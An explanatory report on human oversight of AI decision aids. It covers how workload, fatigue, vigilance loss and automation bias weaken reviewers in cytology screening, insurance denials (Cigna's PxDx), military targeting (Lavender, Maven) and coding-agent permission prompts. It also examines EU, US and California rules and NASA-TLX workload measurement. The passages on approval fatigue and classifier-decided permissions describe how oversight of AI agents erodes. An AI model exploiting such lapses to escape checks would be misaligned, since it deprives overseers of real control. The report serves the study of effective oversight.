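# Limits on workload, fatigue and acceptance for people who work with AI decision aids

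## What is being limited when people work with an AI decision aid?

An AI decision aid is a computer system that produces a recommendation, score, alert or highlighted region for a person to use in making a decision. Such systems are used in medical screening, air traffic control, insurance claims and military targeting. The person, called the operator, or the reviewer when the work arrives case by case, can accept, change or reject the output. In high-stakes work that power is the safeguard, but the person has to notice when the machine is wrong, which takes time, alertness and some willingness to disagree. Older safety-critical trades protect these with numerical limits, such as maximum hours in the cockpit or slides per day. Whether similar limits could work for people who check AI depends on what exactly they would restrict.

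### One slide, start to finish

A cytologist is a laboratory specialist who examines cells from a cervical smear for cancer and for the changes that precede it. One slide holds between 5,000 and 100,000 cells, which cytologists traditionally search under a microscope. In many US laboratories they now work on screen with Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a scanner photographs the slide and a neural network picks out cells and clusters that look clinically relevant. The screen shows them in a gallery of five rows with six pictures each, and the cytologist can call up six more per row. The rows follow diagnostic categories, with priority given to abnormal cells in the first four and the last reserved for infectious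 organisms.

The software recommends where to look, and by implication where not to, but it does not give a diagnosis. The cytologist must review the whole gallery before reaching an interpretation, can zoom around an image of the entire slide, and should check the glass slide under the microscope if in doubt. Abnormal cases go on to a pathologist, while the cytologist is usually the last person to review negative ones.

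Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, timed this work at a laboratory in Dallas. Cytologists averaged 64.8 seconds per case with the gallery and 133.2 seconds with the older imaging system, which selects 22 fields of view on the slide. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, found from the same laboratory's records that the daily caseload per cytologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7 after the switch. Hologic employees co-wrote both papers. Of the cases after the switch, 91.8% were negative and 0.6% fell in the most serious group, so a cytologist reading 94.7 cases a day would see roughly one serious case every two working days.

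### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Nothing leaves the laboratory until the cytologist has decided. In other jobs, the person has a different role. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a 2025 seminar talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished several roles. A person who approves the system's output is a "human in the loop". A person who watches the system run by itself and can intervene is usually called a "human on the loop". A person may also examine an output only later, for instance after someone contests it. She adds that monitoring can cover every output or only a sample.

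These positions need different kinds of attention. Someone who approves each decision has to make a fresh judgement every time. They always have something to do, and the risk is that the work becomes routine, because the ninetieth gallery of the day looks much like the previous eighty-nine. They run short of time for each case.

Monitoring is mostly waiting, but the person has to keep track of what the system is doing in case they need to act. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) points out that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at a few seconds' notice doesn't have time to do this. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate two tasks that are often both called "monitoring".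 In a handover, the person takes control because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to notice that an output is inadequate and decide whether to override it. An alarm can signal a handover, but there may be no sign of an error, because a wrong output may look exactly like a right one.

Auditing afterwards is the least hurried form of review. For example, under US laboratory rules in the eCFR (the online text of federal regulations), when a patient turns out to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. The second reader has time and knows that something may well be there, which makes the search much easier than the first. But for this patient, the warning comes late.

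One organisation can need all of these at once. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist overrides the AI on a single head scan, a clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many scans, and a committee can restrict the system to certain groups of patients. A limit on caseload matters most to the radiologist, who has to check each result before it does any harm.

### Four ways for the check to weaken

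Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to the time and attention they have. The same 95 slides can therefore be a heavy day's work for a newcomer or someone with other duties, but a light one for a colleague.

Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, attributes it to sleep loss or long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, and workload. ICAO words its definition for aircraft crew, and the UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, applies a general version to air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and managers too. Workload is one cause of fatigue, so the two are hard to separate in practice. They are still different, since a well-rested reviewer can have far too many cases and a night-shift operator with an empty screen can be exhausted.

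The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, puts the limit at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person, so the decrement affects even rested people early in a shift. But her claim concerns a source of information on which very little happens. A cytologist makes a decision every minute or two, and how far the half-hour figure applies to such work is an open question.

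Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Even diligent people can learn to do this when the machine is nearly always right, because their checks rarely find an error. Employers can also encourage it. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine left out

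Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, the software places a harmless cell in a row meant for high-grade lesions, and the cytologist calls the slide abnormal. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software leaves a slide's abnormal cells out of the gallery, and the cytologist reports the slide as negative.

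The FDA's list of risks for the Genius system similarly separates wrong results that arise because the device fails to present abnormal cells in the gallery from errors by users who misread the images or operate the device incorrectly. The main safeguard against the first risk is that cytologists should go to the microscope when they are uncertain, but they cannot be uncertain about an abnormal cell that never appears on the screen. Hologic's *Genius® Cervical AI* page also presents the gallery as sufficient by itself, advertising that reviewers can make an interpretation "using only the AI-generated gallery of images".

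The trial behind the authorisation gives a rough idea of the size of both problems. An expert panel settled the true diagnosis of each slide. Among 2,127 readings of slides that the panel judged abnormal, teams with the AI called 8.3% negative, against 9.9% for teams that searched the glass slide by hand, a difference small enough to be chance. At one of the four sites, teams clearly missed more with the AI (12.3%) than without it (6.8%). These misses include both cells the gallery left out and cells the reader saw but misjudged, so the miss rate is only an upper limit on errors of omission. On normal slides, teams reported a low-grade lesion or worse in 3.3% of readings with the AI and 1.8% by hand. Errors of commission would produce this increase, but so would a gallery that simply puts more borderline cells in front of people.

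Later review is more likely to catch a false alarm than a missed abnormality. Under US rules, a supervisor must confirm every cervical slide that a cytologist finds abnormal before the result reaches the patient, but most negatives get no second review. In the Dallas records, which cover periods before and after the AI was introduced, a single reviewer handled 72.7% of cases.

### Bainbridge's ironies

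Bainbridge's paper is the classic argument that too little work is also dangerous, and that good automation leads to it.

Her starting point is that designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge that nobody has had to recall for months. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few actions and moves the process smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. She argues that after long enough only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but have neither.

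People also stop watching a system closely when it has worked acceptably for a long time. Keeping a written log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. If the computer is faster than they are and weighs more factors, they cannot really check its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge questions what the human monitor's opinion adds if the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough. She calls the monitor's job "very boring but very responsible". Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

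She discusses several remedies but doubts most of them. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. A common proposal for the vigilance problem is to increase the number of signals artificially. She warns against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

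Some of this doesn't apply to someone who reviews cases all day. A cytologist makes diagnoses with the AI as much as without it, and so keeps using at least part of the skill. The part at risk is searching a whole slide, which the software now does. Weatherhead and colleagues followed eight cytologists at a Dallas laboratory through the change. The four more experienced ones also did all the laboratory's quality-control re-reading by hand, on glass, under a microscope. The four newer ones screened cervical cases with the AI and had no other duties; one of them went from 61.1 cases a day to 122.5. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The Dallas arrangement resembles this, but the study counted cases and did not test searching, so it doesn't show whether the newer four are worse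 at the microscope.

People don't necessarily defer more to a machine when they are busier. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators under light loads seemed content to let the computer do most of the assigning, but under heavy loads they stepped in and overrode it much more often. One old observation is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that cutting the caseload will by itself make people more critical of the machine's advice.

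### What a limit can bound

Existing rules and proposals restrict three different quantities.

The most familiar limit is on hours on duty. In aviation, international standards require states to regulate crews' flight time, duty periods and rest. ICAO supports two methods: fixed limits that the state sets, and a performance-based approach in which the airline monitors fatigue with data and manages the risks it finds.

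A throughput limit caps the number of cases, alarms or vehicles that one person handles in a given time. In the US, for example, a cytologist may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours.

The third quantity is acceptance, though the examples fit it less neatly. The same US rules require a laboratory to re-read at least 10% of the cervical cases its staff have judged negative before it reports those results. The cases are selected at random and must include some high-risk patients. This means that at most 90% of negative results can rest on one person's judgment, but it doesn't set how often a cytologist should disagree with the software. It matters a great deal what the second reader examines. In Dallas, the second reader examines the glass slide and so can find cells that the gallery left out, which would be missed again if the second reader looked only at the same thirty pictures.

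Limits on hours are best suited to fatigue, limits on throughput to workload, and limits on acceptance to automation bias. A cytologist who is fresh and well under the daily maximum can still agree with every gallery. None of these limits obviously addresses the vigilance decrement. It sets in within half an hour, far too soon for a limit on shift length to prevent it, and it gets worse when there is little to see, which a lower cap on cases would not change.

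## What do AI rules demand of human reviewers, and what happens in practice?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these by use, such as biometric identification, hiring and access to public benefits. Annex I covers AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems solely for military use are exempt. The Act calls a company that supplies a system a "provider" and an organisation that uses one a "deployer".

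### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 mostly binds providers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people need to be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

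Requiring that reviewers be aware of automation bias is a modest demand, since a provider could plausibly comply with a warning in the manual and a training module. Reviewers can know about a bias and still be swayed by it. Knowing about it makes little difference to a reviewer who gets only a few seconds per case.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article sets no other staffing number and no time for either check. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are the obvious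 users of this technology, so the exception could exempt much of its use.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people they assign to oversight must have competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could well include enough time, but the article doesn't define it, and another paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. In the May 2026 text, the article's only time periods were a minimum of six months for keeping the system's logs and a maximum of 48 hours for obtaining official authorisation in certain police searches. Neither article sets maximum hours on duty, a caseload or a review time.

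If the logs record when a recommendation appeared and when the reviewer responded, an inspector could work out how long reviewers take. But these articles give the inspector no figure to compare this with. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more broadly that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a demand for "effective" oversight. Checking that a person would know when to press a stop button is much harder than checking that the button exists.

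No deployer has to comply with these duties yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet these duties for it, unless someone substantially redesigns the tool.

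### How much time is sufficient?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more direct about time. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a September 2025 paper on human oversight, recommends that organisations give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". This is advice, and the EDPS makes clear that it is not interpreting the law.

The EDPS's recommendation doesn't specify a minimum review time, for a reason that seems sound. The EDPS compares two tasks that involve the same photograph. Confirming that it shows a person driving takes only a moment, while judging whether the driver is committing an offence takes longer. A single minimum would be too long for the first task or too short for the second. The EDPS could still have set a separate minimum for each type of task, but it didn't. It does want external auditors to check whether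 reviewers have enough time and information to intervene.

The EDPS also treats working conditions as part of oversight. It asks for stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours, and cites content moderators as an example of poor conditions. Many work for subcontractors and must judge within seconds whether a post flagged by software is harmful. The material includes graphic violence and child abuse, and the moderators often have no mental health support.

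In several of the paper's other cases, employers hindered human review. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but they worked under performance targets that rewarded volume, and many processed notices without a proper review. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, advisers at public employment offices could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. But the advisers had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Where managers prohibited overrides, more time per case would have made little difference.

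The paper also distinguishes between sequential and parallel review, which matters for the AI Act's two-person check. In sequential review, the second person confirms or challenges the first one's decision. In parallel review, neither knows what the other decided, so the second person cannot simply agree with a colleague. The Act's word "separately" seems to favor parallel review, but the article does not expressly forbid showing the second person the first one's answer.

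### Urgent decisions under US medical software rules

In the United States, a shortage of time can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates a piece of software. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about patients, from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the agency revised its interpretation of the four criteria in January 2026.

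FDA holds that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. According to its guidance, automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, since the user can't adequately consider other information. FDA cites a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings for this. The EDPS makes a similar point about time pressure, citing a 2017 publication by Cummings that appears to be a reprint of the same paper. The two regulators may therefore be relying on one source, which mainly concerns aviation.

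Software that fails the fourth criterion is legal, but it remains a medical device under the FDA's oversight. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if it meets the other criteria. If the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA does intend to enforce them. The Genius system is a device for a different reason, because it analyses medical images. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

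The fourth criterion concerns the decision that the software supports, not the clinic that uses it or how many patients its doctors see. FDA's guidance, which is not binding, gives an example of exempt software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The manufacturer expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the underlying guidelines, but a doctor with a full waiting room may not have that time.

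### California's law on insurance denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer uses AI, an algorithm or another software tool to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

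The bill sets no minimum time for this, but the statute it amended limits how long an insurer can take to decide. When the bill passed, the limit was five business days for an ordinary request for care and 72 hours if the patient faced an imminent and serious threat to their health. These deadlines protect patients from waiting, but an insurer with too few doctors can meet them by making each doctor decide faster.

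### 1.2 seconds per denial

By 2023, many US states required health insurers' doctors to review denials on medical grounds. That year, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, did these reviews. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company will pay. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patients' files, and a doctor who used to work there recalled that a batch of 50 took only ten seconds.

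One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which at 1.2 seconds each is about 40 hours of work. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a physician, kept appealing. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

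Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes for common, relatively low-cost procedures, and said it was not AI or an algorithm. The review takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. Cigna also says that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, that its denials make up less than 1% of the company's claims, and that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports the company's account that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time.

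The 94% figure doesn't rebut the accusation, which concerns the claims that the software did not pay automatically. The cap of 50 claims per batch is also consistent with the former doctor's account of clearing 50 claims in ten seconds, because it doesn't limit how fast a doctor clears a batch or how many batches a doctor clears in a day.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is consistent with some careful reviews. If a doctor cleared 99 claims at 0.2 seconds each, the pace the former doctor described, and then spent 100 seconds on the hundredth, the average would be 1.2 seconds. But at most 2% of the claims can have had a full minute each, because a larger share would push the average above 1.2 seconds even if the others took no time.

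A short review can be careful. The cytologists in Dallas averaged about a minute per case with the AI, and checking a mismatch between two codes may well take less. Cigna's strongest reply would be that most mismatches are trivial and don't need a minute. But the codes alone could not show whether the blood test was justified for that particular patient. The outside reviewer established that from his medical record.

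The courts have not settled the matter. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that a federal judge in Sacramento let part of a proposed class action go ahead, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Whether PxDx counts as AI would matter little under California's newer law, which also covers other software tools.

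### Targets in Gaza and Iran

Military review times are much harder to establish, because outsiders rarely see the records. The best-known figure comes from *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published in April 2024. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war in Gaza, an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and doing dozens a day. The check was mainly to make sure that the target was a man. According to the sources, the army had examined a sample of the system's results by hand and knew that about 10% were wrong.

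The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military criteria.

The twenty-second figure is one officer's recollection, not a measured average. What he checked may matter more than how long he took. Checking that the target is a man can reveal that a militant's phone now belongs to a woman, but it can't distinguish a militant from a police officer or from another man with the same name. The sources described both kinds of error. If 10% of the names were wrong, someone who approved 50 a day would approve about five wrong ones, minus any that this check caught.

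For the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, the available figure is the pace of strikes, not the time spent reviewing each target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But if 100 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent more than two hours per target. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war began.

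One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

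These explanations would call for different remedies. If reviewers ignored warnings because they had too many targets, giving them fewer to review in the same time might have helped. If the intelligence was out of date, more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check newer information. Someone who checks a recommendation against the same outdated records it was based on will probably confirm it, however long they take.

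### Permission requests from coding agents

AI coding agents write and run software on a user's computer, and commonly ask permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. The company was concerned about "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It introduced an optional mode in which an AI classifier decides on many of the requests for the user.

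This figure is an acceptance rate, and it is ambiguous in a different way from a review time. Suppose that 7 in every 100 requests are harmful or unwanted. An approval rate of 93% could mean that users refused exactly those seven and made every decision correctly, or that they refused seven at random and let about 93% of the harmful requests through. The figure also excludes actions the agent took without asking, for example because the user had switched the requests off.

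The EDPS reports a similar number for VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, where the stakes are much higher. An external audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often the officers departed from VioGén's recommendations in the cases where it was wrong.

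## How are workload and fatigue measured?

A limit on cases or hours depends on some estimate of reviewers' workload and fatigue. Review times and acceptance rates don't measure either. Researchers estimate workload by asking people about it, giving them a second task, attaching sensors to them, or calculating how much of their time the job takes up. They measure fatigue mainly with a reaction-time test and short ratings of sleepiness.

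Researchers don't agree on what these methods should measure. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) cite a count of 68 definitions of mental workload in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review for researchers in human-computer interaction. Some definitions concern the task, some the effort a person puts in, and some the results. If a reviewer approves a hard case in five seconds with little thought, the workload is high under the first kind of definition and very low under the second.

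### NASA-TLX

The most widely used measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland developed it in the 1980s at a research centre of NASA, the US space agency, originally for aviation. People do a task and then rate it on six scales. The manual that NASA issued with the computer version defines them roughly as follows:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
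- Physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and similar activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt from the pace of the work.
- Performance: how successful the person thinks they were, and how satisfied they are with that.
- Effort: how hard they had to work to reach that level of performance.
- Frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

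Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, and the software converts the person's mark on the line to a rating between 0 and 100. Five of the lines run from low to high. Performance runs from good to poor, so a high rating means the person thinks they did badly. The manual warns that this order has confused some people.

An earlier version of the NASA Task Load Index (TLX) had nine scales, including one for fatigue. NASA's researchers dropped the fatigue scale because they found it irrelevant to workload. A TLX score therefore does not measure fatigue, although people sometimes treat it as a general measure of strain.

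The second half of the procedure sets the weights. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The overall score is the sum of each weight times its rating, divided by 15:

TLX = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

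Suppose a cytologist has just finished a hurried morning of screening and gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Temporal demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 960 |

The score is 960 / 15 = 64. The plain average of the six ratings is 48, mostly because physical demand, which hardly matters in this job, counts as much as each of the other ratings.

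Hart and Staveland used weights to reduce disagreement between raters, who mean different things by workload. Some think mainly of time pressure, while others feel that if they did well, the load can't have been high. Many researchers skip the weighting and use the plain average, called the "raw" TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) still recommends the full procedure, because the two averages can differ a lot in particular cases, as they do for this cytologist.

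*Weight watchers* points out that the pairwise choices used for weighting don't let anyone say directly that two scales matter equally. Someone who answers consistently will always end up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their top scale gets a third of the total weight and their bottom scale gets none, even if they thought that all six mattered about the same. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* raises a more basic doubt about both versions. Adding or averaging ratings makes sense only if the step from 40 to 50 is as big as the step from 70 to 80, and nobody had investigated whether the scales support that kind of arithmetic.

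### Why there is no danger score

A workload limit would be easy to write if everyone agreed on a score, such as 70, above which workload is too high. Hart calls such a score a "redline" and thought in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a useful one, because workload ratings are relative. People judge a task against whatever they did just before, and they stretch or compress the scale to fit the range of tasks they have met in the experiment.

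Researchers have set cut-offs anyway, and these differ. *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* calls scores from 50 to 79 high and scores above that very high. The abstract of a study of physicians, listed on the Science.gov page *Sample records for workload assessment task*, associates scores of about 50 or more with reduced performance in other industries. *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk* sets the cut-off for nurses at 65, because the average score in earlier studies of nurses was 65.24. That cut-off is hard to defend as a safety threshold, because using the average will put roughly half of all nurses at "high risk" whether or not any of them are making mistakes.

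The same test gives very different workload scores in different laboratories. The Multi-Attribute Task Battery is a desktop simulation of cockpit work, with a target to track, gauges to watch and fuel to manage. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* found that across 19 articles, scores on the TLX questionnaire averaged 25.3 for easy versions of the test and 62.8 for hard ones. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and from 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either. The rate of events explained 74% of the variation in scores among the hard versions and only 23% among the easy ones, which suggests that the questionnaire tracks task demands less well when little is happening.

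Published scores offer a more modest reference point. *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* (Hertzum, 2021) collected raw TLX scores from 37 studies of real clinical work. The median was 47, and a fifth of the studies reported 70 or more. Nurses averaged 63 and physicians 40. The overall mean was 49, which matches the figure Hertzum cites for real-life work across a range of fields.

The cytologist's raw score of 48 would be close to the median for clinical work. Someone who looked up the weighted score of 64 in Hertzum's table would wrongly place the same morning between the 70th and 80th percentiles, because the table excludes weighted scores. A percentile only shows how unusual a score is, so if most hospital wards are overloaded, an overloaded ward will look normal.

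Ratings can also fail to match performance. Hardy and Hinkin (2022), in *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, gave the cockpit simulation to 32 adults with HIV, which can impair attention. When participants went from tracking a target alone to doing all three tasks at once, their tracking error more than doubled and their overall TLX rose from 54 to 66, but their ratings of their own performance barely changed, from 45.8 to 46.6. The study had no control group, so healthy workers may judge their own performance more accurately. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on reviewers to report that their checking has got worse. Some people who tracked the target well also reported very high mental demand, so good performance doesn't rule out a heavy workload.

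The questionnaire is quick. Participants in a simulated-flight experiment, *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, needed about 30 seconds for all six ratings and 15 comparisons. The larger drawback is that people normally fill it in after the task, when the cases they reviewed have already gone out. The delay does little harm to accuracy, since NASA found that ratings given later, while watching a replay, closely matched ratings given during the task. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulated agents to forecast scores before anyone does the task. A forecast could help an employer choose a caseload, but it couldn't show that a particular reviewer is struggling at a given moment.

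### Single-scale ratings

The simplest alternative is to ask for one number. With the Bedford scale, pilots answer a few yes-or-no questions about their spare capacity to reach a rating from 1 to 10. Researchers using Instantaneous Self-Assessment prompt air traffic controllers every few minutes to press one of five keys, ranging from under-used to overloaded. A single rating means little, but ratings that keep rising during a shift show that workload is building up.

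There is some dispute about how much information is lost by measuring workload with a single rating. *Investigating the Task Load* cites work by Keith Hendy and colleagues which suggests that a single scale gives a good estimate of workload. NASA found that its combined score varied substantially less between raters than a single rating did. The separate ratings behind the combined score also show where the load comes from. An employer who sees high temporal demand can slow the work down, and one who sees high frustration may need to provide better software.

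People also ignore frequent prompts. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week stay in a simulated lunar base where even researchers directly involved in the experiment struggled to regularly complete short reports on their own condition. Operators are probably most likely to skip a prompt when they are busiest, which is when the ratings are most needed. A supervisor could treat a missed prompt as a sign of overload, but this would cause false alarms when operators are only taking a break.

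### Secondary tasks

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main job leaves. In a common version for drivers, a small light comes on every few seconds, and the driver presses a button when they see it. The experimenter records how long each response takes and how many lights the driver misses. Slower responses mean driving takes up more of the driver's attention. Unlike a rating, this measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how they are doing.

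The method works only if people keep putting the main task first. If they take attention away from the road to watch for the light, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that they had attention to spare. The extra task also adds to the load it is supposed to measure, which is acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify when the main task is finding cancer.

The choice of second task also matters. Babaei and colleagues summarise the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that people have separate pools of attention, for example for seeing and for hearing, so two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual and an auditory one. A cytologist might answer a spoken prompt promptly while her eyes are fully occupied with the gallery, and an experimenter would then wrongly conclude that she could take on more slides. A second visual task would be a better test of her spare capacity,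 but it would also interfere more with the screening.

### Heart, eye and brain signals

Sensors can record the body's response to work without a questionnaire. As mental load increases, the intervals between heartbeats tend to become more even, the pupils widen, and the brain's electrical activity shifts between frequency bands. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records this activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the study of physicians listed by Science.gov, researchers tracked the pupil size and blink rate of nine physicians throughout treatment planning but gave the TLX only at the end of each case.

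All these signals also respond to things other than workload and fatigue. Pupils widen in a dim room, and the heart speeds up after coffee or a flight of stairs. Resting levels also differ a lot from person to person, so the software needs a baseline for each person, possibly a new one each day.

To interpret the signals, researchers also need to know how high the workload really was, and they often use the questionnaire to find out. *Cognitive Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers*, which tries to detect workload from a small number of EEG channels, had 41 people rate four traffic scenarios on the TLX and used the scores to characterise the load in each. A detector trained on such ratings inherits their weaknesses. Babaei and colleagues note that different measures of workload often diverge when task demand changes, and that this is a problem for the view that they all measure one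 underlying thing.

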